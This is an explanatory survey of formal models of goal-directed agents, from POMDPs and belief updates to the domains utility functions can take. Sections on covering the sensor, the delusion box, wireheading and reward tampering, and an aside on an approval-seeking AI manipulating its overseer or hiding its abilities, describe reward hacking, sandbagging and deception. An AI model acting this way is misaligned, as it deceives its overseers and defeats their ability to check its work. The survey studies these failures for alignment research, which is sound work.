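# Formal Models of Goal-Directed Agents and Embedded Agency

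## What are the parts of a formal model of an agent?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* counts people, dogs, worms, lamps, trading programs and corporations as agents. A formal model of an agent specifies mathematically which states the surroundings can be in, how actions change those states, what information reaches the agent, and which outcomes count as better. Engineers use such models to plan robot movements and machine maintenance, economists use them to describe buyers and sellers, and computer scientists use them in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error.

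The models also have a more philosophical use. People explain the behaviour of animals, firms and software in terms of beliefs and goals, and a formal model defines "belief" and "goal" precisely enough to prove things about them. Much of the theory concerns the limits of such explanations, particularly what an observer can infer about beliefs and goals from behaviour alone. A separate difficulty is that any real agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, while the standard models place it outside. The study of agents as parts of their world is called embedded agency.

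The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives clues about the state of the world but may never see the state itself. Several notations are in use, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introductory survey for mathematicians, gives a compact one.

### The environment

Consider a heater controller in a room that is either warm or cold. A cheap sensor reports the temperature and is right 80% of the time. At each time step the controller either heats or waits. Heating makes the room warm at the next step with probability 0.9, whatever the temperature now. Waiting keeps a warm room warm with probability 0.7 and leaves a cold room cold. A warm room is worth 1 per step, and each use of the heater costs 0.4. In Levine's letters, the whole problem is a tuple $(Z, X, A, p, T, u, N)$:

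| Part | Symbol | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| States | $Z$ | warm, cold |
| Observations | $X$ | the readings "warm" and "cold" |
| Actions | $A$ | heat, wait |
| Starting probabilities | $p(z)$ | 0.5 warm, 0.5 cold |
| Observation rule | $p(x \mid z)$ | the reading matches the state with probability 0.8 |
| Transition function | $T(z' \mid z, a)$ | heat: warm with probability 0.9; wait: warm stays warm with probability 0.7, cold stays cold |
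| Utility function | $u$ | 1 for each warm step, minus 0.4 for each heating |
| Number of steps | $N$ | 2, for a single decision that matters |

A state is a full description of the environment at one time step. It must include enough that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action, so that knowing earlier states would not change them. This is the Markov property, which gives the model part of its name. If the walls of the room stored heat, "warm" and "cold" would no longer be enough as states, because a room that had been warm for hours would cool more slowly than one that had just warmed up. The modeller would have to add the temperature of the walls to the state.

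Models differ in what an observation may depend on. In Levine's model, as in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026), it depends only on the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, let it depend on the last action too, and *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026), a paper on a planning method, adds the previous state. The difference matters little because, as Kaelbling and colleagues note, a model in which observations depend on the previous state can be converted into one with a larger set of states in which they do not.

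If the observation always reveals the state, the POMDP reduces to a Markov decision process, or MDP. The heated room would become an MDP if its sensor were perfect. An MDP still contains uncertainty about what an action will do, but none about the current state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also removes the reward and the discount factor, which leaves only states, actions and a transition function. The result, a controlled Markov process, describes how a world responds to actions without specifying a goal, so a theorist can attach many different goals to the same world.

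### Histories, policies and trajectories

By step $t$ the agent has received $t$ observations and taken $t-1$ actions. Their sequence is the history, $h_t = (x_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x_t)$. A policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ is a rule, possibly random, that gives an action for every history.

A policy should use the whole history, not just the latest observation, because different situations can look the same. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridor junctions look alike. A robot that reacts only to its current observation must do the same thing at every junction that looks the same, even if one is next to its destination and another is two floors away. A robot that remembers its earlier turns may be able to tell them apart.

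A trajectory is a complete run of the system, with the states the agent never sees: $\tau = (z_1, x_1, a_1, \ldots, z_N, x_N, a_N)$. Once the policy is fixed, every trajectory has a probability,

$$Q_\pi(\tau) = \Bigl[\prod_{t=1}^{N} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Bigr] \times \Bigl[p(z_1)\, p(x_1 \mid z_1) \prod_{t=2}^{N} T(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, p(x_t \mid z_t)\Bigr].$$

The formula multiplies the probability of the first state by the probability of each observation, each action and each change of state. The agent influences which trajectory happens only through its policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, which gives the probability of each action. The other factors are part of the model of the world.

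One policy for $N = 2$ is "heat if the first reading is 'cold', otherwise wait". The controller always waits at the second step because heating then would cost 0.4 and warm the room only after the count has stopped. In one possible run, the room is cold, the sensor reads "cold", the controller heats, the room is warm, the sensor reads "warm", and the controller waits. The probability of this run is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.288$. There are 64 sequences of this form for two steps and more than a billion for ten, so listing them all is not a practical way to plan.

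### The belief state

The controller cannot see whether the room is warm, but it can assign a probability to it. Levine writes $q_t$ for the agent's belief at step $t$, a probability distribution over the present state given the history. The belief changes at every step by a calculation in two parts. First, before the new reading arrives, the agent pushes its old belief through the transition function to get a prediction:

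$$\bar q_t(z') = \sum_{z} q_{t-1}(z)\, T(z' \mid z, a_{t-1}) \quad \text{for } t \ge 2.$$

Then it corrects the prediction in the light of the reading, by Bayes's rule:

$$q_t(z) = \frac{p(x_t \mid z)\, \bar q_t(z)}{\sum_{z'} p(x_t \mid z')\, \bar q_t(z')}.$$

At the first step, the controller's prediction is its prior, a 0.5 probability that the room is warm. Suppose the sensor reads "warm". The probability that the room is warm and the sensor reads "warm" is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and the probability that the room is cold and the sensor reads "warm" is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The controller's belief that the room is warm therefore becomes $0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8$. If the sensor reads "cold" instead, the same calculation gives 0.2.

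In the second round, the belief also depends on what happened in the first. Suppose the first reading was "cold" and the controller heated. Heating works with probability 0.9 from either state, so the predicted belief in warmth is 0.9. If the next reading is also "cold", the two products are $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, and the belief falls only to $0.18/0.26 \approx 0.69$, compared with 0.2 after the first "cold" reading.

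The belief state is central to the theory because it is what Kaelbling and colleagues call a sufficient statistic. Someone who knows the agent's current belief, properly computed, would learn nothing more about the present state from the list of past actions and observations. An agent can therefore discard the history and keep only the belief. Planning in a POMDP then becomes planning in a fully observed problem, the belief MDP, whose "states" are beliefs. But even the two-state room has infinitely many beliefs, one for every number between 0 and 1. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* also notes that the exact update becomes intractable when the state space is large or continuous. One reason is that the denominator in Bayes's rule is a sum or integral over every state the world could be in.

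### Choosing by expected utility

What the agent is trying to bring about enters through the utility function $u(\tau)$, which gives a number to each trajectory (utility can also attach to other objects, such as single states or histories). The rule of choice is to pick a policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)].$$

In reinforcement learning, the utility is usually a sum of rewards, one per time step, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each step of delay. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum for an agent whose run has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at every step. The usual justification for maximising expected utility is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives the rule from conditions on preferences.

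If the controller plans one step ahead, heating is worth $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$ regardless of its belief. Waiting is worth 0.7 times the probability that the room is warm now.

| First reading | Belief that the room is warm | Value of heating | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cold" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | heat |
| "warm" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 | wait |

Comparing whole policies gives the same answer. The two readings are equally likely, so heating only after "cold" is worth $(0.5 + 0.56)/2 = 0.53$ on average. Always heating is worth 0.50, never heating 0.35, and heating only after "warm" 0.32. All four values leave out the 0.5 that the first step contributes under every policy. Without the sensor, the best policy is to always heat, which is worth 0.50. The sensor is therefore worth 0.03 per decision, and an engineer should leave it out if it costs more than that.

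The break-even point is the belief at which $0.7q = 0.5$, or about 0.71. Below it the best attainable value is a flat 0.5, and above it the value rises with the belief. This is an instance of a general result. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that with finitely many decisions left, the best attainable value is always a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief, which means its graph is made of straight segments and bends only upwards. The value is high at beliefs near certainty, where the agent can fit its action to the state, and this is why information has value.

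Looking only one step ahead, however, can lead the controller to choose the wrong action in this room. Suppose two decisions remain, and the first reading was "warm". If the controller waits, it expects 0.56 now and faces the next decision with a predicted belief of 0.56. The best choice then is worth about 0.546 on average over the two possible readings. If it heats, it expects only 0.5 now but faces the next decision with a predicted belief of 0.9, worth 0.634. The totals are 1.106 for waiting and 1.134 for heating. With two decisions left, the controller should heat after either reading, because the added warmth carries over. Levine's rule already covers this case because it is defined over complete policies and complete trajectories. The one-step controller satisfies the rule only when the next step is the last one that counts.

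### The world, the model of the world, and the memory

All these calculations used the controller's own numbers, which may not match how the room behaves. $T^*$ denotes the environment's true transition function, and $T$ denotes the one in the agent's world model. In Levine's account, the world model is the pair $(p, T)$, where $p$ is the agent's version of how states produce observations and $T$ is its version of how actions change states. Levine illustrates a mismatch between model and environment with a drone that has a friendly goal but sets a pizza down in highway traffic because its map labels the highway as the delivery address.

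If someone opens a window in the heated room, a warm room might stay warm under waiting with probability 0.5 instead of 0.7. After a "warm" reading, the controller still computes 0.56 for waiting and waits, although waiting is now worth only $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ and heating would be better. The controller applies Bayes's rule and compares the two values correctly, so its only error is in $T$. Planning over beliefs likewise yields the best behaviour only if the model is correct. In the belief MDP, an agent collects reward according to how probable it thinks the good states are. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this reward is genuine, rather than a product of wishful thinking, because their agent builds its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so believed and actual probabilities agree. The controller's model is wrong once the window is open, so its believed probabilities no longer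 match the actual ones.

In this model, the controller cannot learn about the window from experience, because the update changes $q_t$ but never $(p, T)$. Levine mentions that unknown features of the dynamics can instead be treated as further hidden coordinates of the state. The room would then have four states (warm or cold, window open or shut), and the controller would learn about the window along with the temperature through the ordinary belief update. This works only for possibilities that the modeller thought to include, so a controller with these four states could not identify a broken heater.

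Richens and colleagues use the term "world model" more narrowly, for an approximation of the true transition function in which every estimated transition probability is within some $\epsilon$ of the true one. By that definition, the controller has a world model with error 0.2 once the window is open. Levine's definition sets no standard of accuracy, so the claim that a system "has a world model" is much stronger under Richens and colleagues' definition, especially if $\epsilon$ is small.

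Memory is a separate matter from both the world and the model of it. A policy is a function of the entire history, but a physical device has access only to what it has stored. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call the stored part the agent state. With $m_t$ for its content at step $t$, it follows an update rule of the form

$$m_{t+1} = \phi(m_t, x_{t+1}, a_t),$$

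and the agent chooses its action from $m_t$ alone. The content might be a belief state, but it might equally be the last four readings, or the position of a dial. The belief state is a demanding choice, since keeping it up to date takes a lot of computation and requires a world model to begin with.

Terminology makes the confusion worse. *Agents and Environments* uses "belief state" for anything the agent remembers, including a program's place in a list of instructions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses separate letters for the state of the world, the observation and the agent's internal state, but notes that writers usually use $s_t$ for all three in the fully observed case. This is harmless in an MDP, but a reader who keeps the habit in a POMDP will mistake the agent's internal state for the state of the world.

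In the heated room, the one-step controller updates its belief exactly, yet it acts just as a simple switch wired to the sensor would, with no belief, world model or memory. After heating, the controller's predicted belief is always 0.9. It waits only when its belief is above 0.71, so after waiting the prediction lies between 0.5 and 0.7. From any prediction between 0.5 and 0.9, a "warm" reading raises the belief to at least 0.80, and a "cold" reading lowers it to at most 0.69. The break-even point lies between these two figures, so however long the controller runs, it heats after every "cold" and waits after every "warm", as the switch would.

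In other problems, an agent needs memory to do well. In a well-known example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door gives 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Each time the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random and the problem restarts. After one sound, opening the opposite door is worth $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so an agent with no memory can only open at a loss or listen for ever. After two sounds that agree, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door is worth about 6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. A small counter is enough to carry this out, without computing any probabilities.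 If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five and the counter must be larger.

Sinha and Mahajan give a sufficient condition for an agent to do as well with a given memory as with its full history. The memory must predict both the expected reward of each action and its own next value as well as the full history would. The belief state meets this condition, but a fixed window of recent observations generally does not. The latest reading in the heated room also fails, since "cold" goes with a belief of 0.2 on one occasion and 0.69 on another, yet it is enough to reproduce the one-step controller. An agent that remembers everything gains nothing from choosing its actions at random, but one with a limited memory sometimes does. For example, a robot that cannot tell two corridors apart may escape a loop by tossing a coin.

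Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, draw the same distinction in computer science terms. They separate the agent function, an abstract mapping from everything perceived so far to an action, from the program and machine that implement it. Many agent functions cannot be implemented on a given machine because the program would not finish before the action was due. In chess under tournament rules, for example, some function makes the best move every time, but no program on an ordinary computer can compute it before the clock runs out. The expected-utility rule specifies a function, but a separate argument is needed to show that a device could implement it. Russell and Subramanian also treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem rather than part of the agent, and note that an agent may do well by it without representing it. The heater switch and the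 tiger counter, for example, contain no utility function.

### Where the model came from, and the line it draws

The POMDP draws on decision theory, operations research and control theory. Russell and Subramanian credit Ramsey (1931) and von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947) with formalising the idea that a rational agent maximises expected utility, where the expectation is based on the agent's own beliefs rather than the facts. Operations researchers developed Markov decision processes in the 1950s. The partially observed version came from control theory, in Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Smallwood and Sondik illustrated their version with a maintenance problem in which the controller has to infer a machine's internal condition from its output. Kaelbling and colleagues then set out these methods for artificial intelligence researchers.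 Control engineers use "controller" and "plant" for what artificial intelligence textbooks call the agent and the environment.

All these traditions begin by dividing the world into an agent and an environment. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) make this division explicit. They first fix an interface, which is a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. They then define an agent as any function from histories to probabilities of actions, and an environment as any function from histories to probabilities of observations. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Formally, the room acts on the heater controller just as much as the controller acts on the room, and only the modeller's choice of whose utility to maximise distinguishes them.

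The modeller also chooses where to draw the line between agent and environment, and it need not follow the casing of the device. In the heated room, the sensor's 20% error rate is part of $p(x \mid z)$ and the heater's 10% failure rate is part of $T$, so both devices belong to the environment, and the agent is only the rule that turns readings into commands. *Agents and Environments* distinguishes a controller, which receives percepts and sends commands, from a body, which has sensors and motors and carries the percepts and commands between the controller and the world. The book treats the body and the outside world together as what the controller has to deal with. It also mentions that a body can do things that bypass the controller, as when somebody presses a robot's stop button.

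The boundary between agent and environment is fixed in this model. An agent that interacts with its environment only through fixed inputs and outputs is called dualistic or Cartesian. The heater controller is one, and so is the idealised learner AIXI. The tuple for the heated room has no state in which the controller's circuit has burnt out, no action that rewires it, and no heat from its processor. A modeller can add a state called "controller broken", but the policy $\pi$ will still give an action for every history that includes that state, as if something else had broken. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes part of this problem to the field's habit of using canonical models of the environment, the MDP and the POMDP, without an agreed model of the agent. This makes it hard to pose general questions about the boundary between the two, limits on an agent's resources,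 or agents embedded in their environments.

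## What can a goal be a function of?

The heater controller's utility function gives 1 for each warm step and subtracts 0.4 for each heating, so it depends on both the room and the controller's actions. A designer might instead give the controller 1 for each "warm" reading. After its first reading, the one-step controller would act the same way under either function. Under the new one, heating scores higher than waiting after "cold" (0.34 against 0.28), and waiting scores higher than heating after "warm" (0.54 against 0.34). But the best actions under the two functions differ once the controller can change the reading without changing the room. Saying that an agent has a utility function is therefore incomplete without specifying the function's domain, the set of things to which it assigns numbers.

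### Cartesian world models

In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) classify the possible domains of a goal. They start from a POMDP, remove the reward and add the agent's internal states. The resulting model has four sets (environmental states $E$, observations $O$, internal states $I$ and actions $A$) and four maps connecting them.

| Map | What it does | In the heated room |
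|---|---|---|
| *observe* | gives the probability of each observation, from the new state and the last action | the sensor, right 80% of the time |
| *orient* | gives the probability of each new internal state, from the observation and the old internal state | the belief update |
| *decide* | picks an action from the internal state | "heat if the belief in warmth is below 0.71" |
| *execute* | gives the probability of each new environmental state, from the old one and the action | the transition function |

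The four sets and the maps *observe*, *orient* and *execute* make up a Cartesian world model. The model omits *decide* because the agent has to choose that map. Xu and Hubinger regard the Cartesian boundary as a feature of the description rather than of the world.

A consequential agent, in their terms, gives utility to members of these four sets and chooses actions for their consequences. Write $c_t$ for the full record of step $t$ (state, internal state, action and observation) and $T$ for the kinds of thing that count. The agent then maximises

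$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t U_T(c_t|_T,\, t)\Bigr],$$

where $c_t|_T$ keeps only those parts of the record that count.

Traditionally, utility is a function of environmental states, as it is for a program that wants as many paperclips as possible in the universe, or a utilitarian who places no value on themselves. Utility can also be a function of observations, as it is for a game-playing program that values seeing a high score, or a person who would enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which replaces contact with reality with pleasant illusions. Somebody who values only their own pleasure has utility over internal states. A robot that only wants to twitch has utility over actions, as do some deontologists, who judge acts by their kind rather than their results. Many agents combine these. A utilitarian who accepts a few absolute prohibitions has utility over both states and actions, as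 does the original heater controller, which has a penalty of 0.4 for heating.

In all of these cases, the utility is a sum of contributions from single steps, but some goals can't be expressed that way. A tenant who wants the temperature to change at most once a day cares about a pattern across many steps. A utility function for that goal must be defined over whole histories, or over whole trajectories if unseen states count too. Critics object that with a domain this wide, any behaviour fits some utility function.

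Xu and Hubinger also consider structural agents, which give utility to the maps themselves. In practice this means *decide*, because the agent's choice does not affect the other three maps, and a utility function over those would be constant. Their main example is an AI system that seeks the approval of a human overseer. A consequential version takes the action that leads to the most approval, which might be to persuade the overseer that it is conscious and deserves reward. A structural version adopts the decision rule of which the overseer would most approve, and an openly manipulative rule would score badly. It might still adopt a rule that only looks safe. (Updateless decision theory also evaluates whole decision rules, but for their effects on the environment.)

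Scoring a decision rule can give an agent a reason to influence which situations it faces, because the score usually averages over the situations in which the agent expects to use the rule. For example, suppose a question-answering system's goal is to match a wise human's answers, averaged over the questions people are likely to ask. If the system models its choice of rule as influencing those questions, it has a reason to hide its abilities so that people ask it only easy ones.

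These categories describe how an agent works inside, and behaviour may not reveal them. For any structural agent with utility over *decide*, there is a consequential agent that acts identically. It considers only the present step and assigns utility 1 to each pair of internal state and action that the favoured rule would produce. The domains within the consequential family are also hard to tell apart. A woman who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality probably cares about the world outside it, but she might care only about her observations and intensely dislike the experience of going in. Xu and Hubinger favour the first description because it is simpler, but accept that the second also fits.

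### Covering the sensor

Suppose the controller has a third action: it can cover the sensor, without penalty, so that the next reading is always "warm". The room then changes as if the controller had waited. Suppose also that only the next step counts. The first reading was "cold", so the controller's belief that the room is warm is 0.2.

| Action | Chance that the room is warm next | Chance that the next reading is "warm" | Value, with utility over states | Value, with utility over readings |
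|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Wait | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cover the sensor | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |

The 0.74 is the chance of a correct "warm" reading plus the chance of a false one, $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$. Subtracting the cost of heating leaves 0.34. A controller with utility over states heats the room, while one with utility over readings covers the sensor and leaves the room cold with probability 0.86.

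Both controllers accept every probability in the table, so the second is not mistaken about the temperature. A better sensor would not help, because heating would be worth only 0.5 to the second controller even with a perfect sensor. That controller does need to know what covering does, because otherwise it would have no reason to try covering. Xu and Hubinger note that an agent that does not know it can fool its sensors may behave just like one that cares about the environment.

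Covering the sensor also destroys information, because the reading is then certain to be "warm" and leaves the belief at its predicted value of 0.14. (The observation rule here depends on the last action. In Levine's notation, the modeller would add "covered" to the state.) A controller with utility over states therefore has a reason to keep its sensor clear even when covering it would not make the room any colder. After a first reading of "warm", waiting and covering are each worth 0.56 over the next step. If two decisions remain, waiting is worth 1.106 in total and covering only 1.06, because a controller that has covered its sensor must make the second decision without an informative reading.

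Utility can also be a function of internal states, such as the controller's own belief that the room is warm. If the controller updates by Bayes's rule, it cannot expect covering to raise that belief, because the average belief after a reading equals the predicted belief before it. Heating is worth 0.5 and covering 0.14, just as with utility over states. If the controller can write to its own memory, however, setting the stored belief to 1 is worth 1, whatever the temperature of the room.

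### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) studied a more powerful version of the cover in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their delusion box stands between the environment and the agent's senses. With each ordinary action, the agent sends the box a program $d$, and when the environment produces an observation $o$, the agent receives $d(o)$. The agents are idealised learners modelled on AIXI, with a prior over computable environments and a utility function over histories. Ring and Orseau compared four such utility functions.

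A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and values that reward. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than $P$, since a working box can show a reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

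$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that averages half the maximum reward will do so by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached some goal, and this utility halves with each step of delay. If the shortest convincing series of observations takes 3 steps and actually reaching the goal would take 10, the agent prefers the box as long as the box's probability of producing that series is above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets 1 for each correct prediction of its next input, also uses the box, since it can make the box output something easy to predict.

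The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, values histories that were improbable under its prior, because these rule out the most candidate environments. The box can only return what the agent has programmed it to return, so using it consistently would stop the agent from learning about the environment behind it. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will avoid doing so. All four utility functions depend only on the history, so a history-based domain does not by itself lead to self-delusion. Self-delusion arises when the agent can manufacture the observations it values more easily than it can get them from the environment. Ring and Orseau present their results as arguments, not full proofs.

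Researchers often call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. It is a malfunction from the designer's point of view, although the reinforcement-learning agent is following its utility function exactly. Xu and Hubinger suspect the concept is confused, since it is unclear whether an agent that values only its own actions would count as wireheading.

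### Utility over the states of a model

An agent has no direct access to states, so utility over states has to attach to the states in its world model. This is simple when a programmer supplies the model. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considered an agent that must learn one. The agent first finds the most probable program $q_0$ that could have produced its history, with shorter programs favoured in advance. It then averages utility over the sequences of hidden states, $z$, through which that program may have passed:

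$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

This is formally still a function of the history, but now the observations serve as evidence about the hidden states.

Hibbard tested the idea on an environment with three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each true or false. At every step, $r$ takes the old value of $s$, and $v$ takes the old value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of the old $r$ and $v$ was true, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but can switch on a delusion box that shows it whatever it chooses. The agent scores 1 whenever one of its action variables matches the unseen $r$.

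An agent that keeps watching can always match $r$, because $r$ is the previous value of $s$, which it has just seen. With the box on, it has to work out $s$ from older observations, so it is right 99% of the time at first and less often as the unseen 1% slips accumulate. It therefore leaves the box off because, as with the covered sensor in the heated room, losing observations leads to worse decisions later. Without random slips, an agent with a correct model could predict everything and would gain nothing from further observation. Hibbard's proof covers this example but not a broad class of agents.

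The example also depends on the agent learning what the box does. Suppose the heater controller had to learn its model from experience, and that a cover, once placed on the sensor, could never come off. The hypotheses "covering warms the room" and "covering only changes the reading" would always predict the same readings, so no evidence from the sensor could distinguish them. A controller whose prior favoured the first hypothesis would cover the sensor in order to warm the room. Hibbard's agent avoids this problem because it can switch the box off again. The observed pattern then usually resumes as if it had never stopped, which is good evidence that the environment kept running while the box was on.

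The designers must also write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's solution is to write it using a description, such as "the variable that the agent does not observe", which the agent later matches to part of the model it learns. Exactly one variable fits the description in his example, but in general none or several might. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, see this as the main drawback of utility over states, because a concept like human happiness is hard to specify in terms of a model that the designers may not be able to interpret. A reward signal avoids the problem, since an evaluator only has to send a high number when satisfied.

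Everitt and Hutter therefore tried to combine the two, with an agent that values states but learns from rewards which states are valuable. The obvious design fails because the agent, though it values states, can gain by tampering with its evidence about which ones are valuable. In their chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or a lost one, and it considers two utility functions. Both give 0 to the neutral position. The first, with probability 2/3, gives −1 to losing, and the second, with probability 1/3, gives 1. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. Only the second function would have produced a reward of 1 in a lost position, so after the update the agent is certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

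Their remedy allows only actions after which the rewards the agent expects to see match those predicted by its beliefs about utility. Under those beliefs, a reward of 1 in the lost position has a probability of only 1/3, but the rigged sensor would give it with certainty, so the restriction forbids the plan. Losing is now worth $\frac{2}{3}(-1) + \frac{1}{3}(1) = -\frac{1}{3}$, and the agent prefers the neutral position. The result applies to an agent that acts once and receives one reward.

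### When the model changes

Defining utility over the states of a model has a further weakness, because the agent may replace the model. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its utility function may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

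De Blanc proposes translating the utility function from the old model's states to the new model's. Suppose $U$ assigns a utility to each old state, and $\phi$ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. Then the expected value of $U$ under $\phi$ is a utility function on the new states. A good $\phi$ is paired with a translation in the other direction, so that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For example, one could predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the present state into the old model, predicting there, and translating back. De Blanc's program searches for the pair of translations that makes these indirect predictions, and the corresponding predictions about sensor readings, as accurate as possible.

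In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation in ten runs maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It maps the middle cell to the old second and third cells with probability about one half each. The new utility function gives 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to the other cells, as most people would expect.

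The ends of a corridor are easy to recognise, though. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. It is hard to say whether that is right, because the original goal doesn't specify how it should apply to a longer corridor. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

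Utility over observations avoids this problem because the possible sequences of observations stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc mentions AIXI as an agent that avoids ontological crises in this way, but finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

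### Goals as conditions on a trajectory

Richens and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, rather than as a number for each state. A simple goal consists of a set $g$ of acceptable state–action pairs and one of three time operators. "Now" requires the present pair to be in $g$, "Next" requires the next pair to be in $g$, and "Eventually" requires a pair at some point in the future to be in $g$.

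Simple goals combine in two ways. A sequence $\langle \varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_n \rangle$ requires the agent to achieve each sub-goal before going on to the next, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. An "or" requires the agent to achieve at least one of several sequences. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or report the fault. Repair is a sequence in which each prescribed action has to produce the right result before the next begins. Reporting is a single "Eventually" goal, which requires that at some point the robot is with an engineer and raises the alarm.

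The best policy for such a goal $\psi$ is the one most likely to produce a trajectory that satisfies it. This is still expected utility, with

$$u(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau \text{ satisfies } \psi, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Under the goal "warm at the next step", heating is worth 0.9 after a "cold" reading, and waiting or covering is worth 0.14. The domain has to be the trajectory because a goal can be a sequence, such as "warm at some point, and cold at some point after that". A run that ends with a cold room satisfies this goal if the room was warm earlier, and fails it otherwise. Every trajectory either passes or fails a goal of this kind, so a single goal cannot express that a warm step adds 1 and a heating subtracts 0.4.

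### Goals as probability distributions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, represents a goal as a probability distribution $g$ over observations. High probability marks the observations that the agent would like to receive. Levine gives the example of a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C. It finds cold surprising by this measure and puts on a coat. The agent prefers policies that keep the following total, known as expected free energy, low:

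$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \Bigl( \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[-\log g(x_t)\bigr] - I_\pi(z_t; x_t) \Bigr).$$

The first term is the average surprise of the expected observation under the goal distribution $g$. If $u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$, the sum of this term over all steps is the negative of expected utility, so minimising that sum alone is the same as maximising expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility over single observations equals $\log g$ for some $g$, up to a constant.

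The new second term, $I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$, is the mutual information between the hidden state and the coming observation, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about the state from the observation. An expected-utility maximiser values information only insofar as it improves decisions. An active-inference agent values it directly, which Levine describes as a substitute for full planning that takes less computation. Together with the goal distribution, the term addresses the old objection that an agent that minimised surprise relative to its own predictions would look for a dark, quiet room and stay there.

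The information term gives the heater controller only a weak reason to leave its sensor alone. A utility of 1 for a "warm" reading and 0 for "cold" corresponds to $g(\text{"warm"}) \approx 0.73$. The controller minimizes expected surprise minus information value. If we ignore the cost of heating and the first reading was again "cold", heating scores 0.57 − 0.07 = 0.50, using natural logarithms. Covering the sensor scores 0.31, with no information value to subtract, so the controller covers it. The goal distribution is a utility over observations in another notation, and it has the same weakness.

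### What a step-by-step reward cannot express

In reinforcement learning, the designer usually states the goal as a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state. Such a reward is Markov because it does not depend on earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task, which are a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

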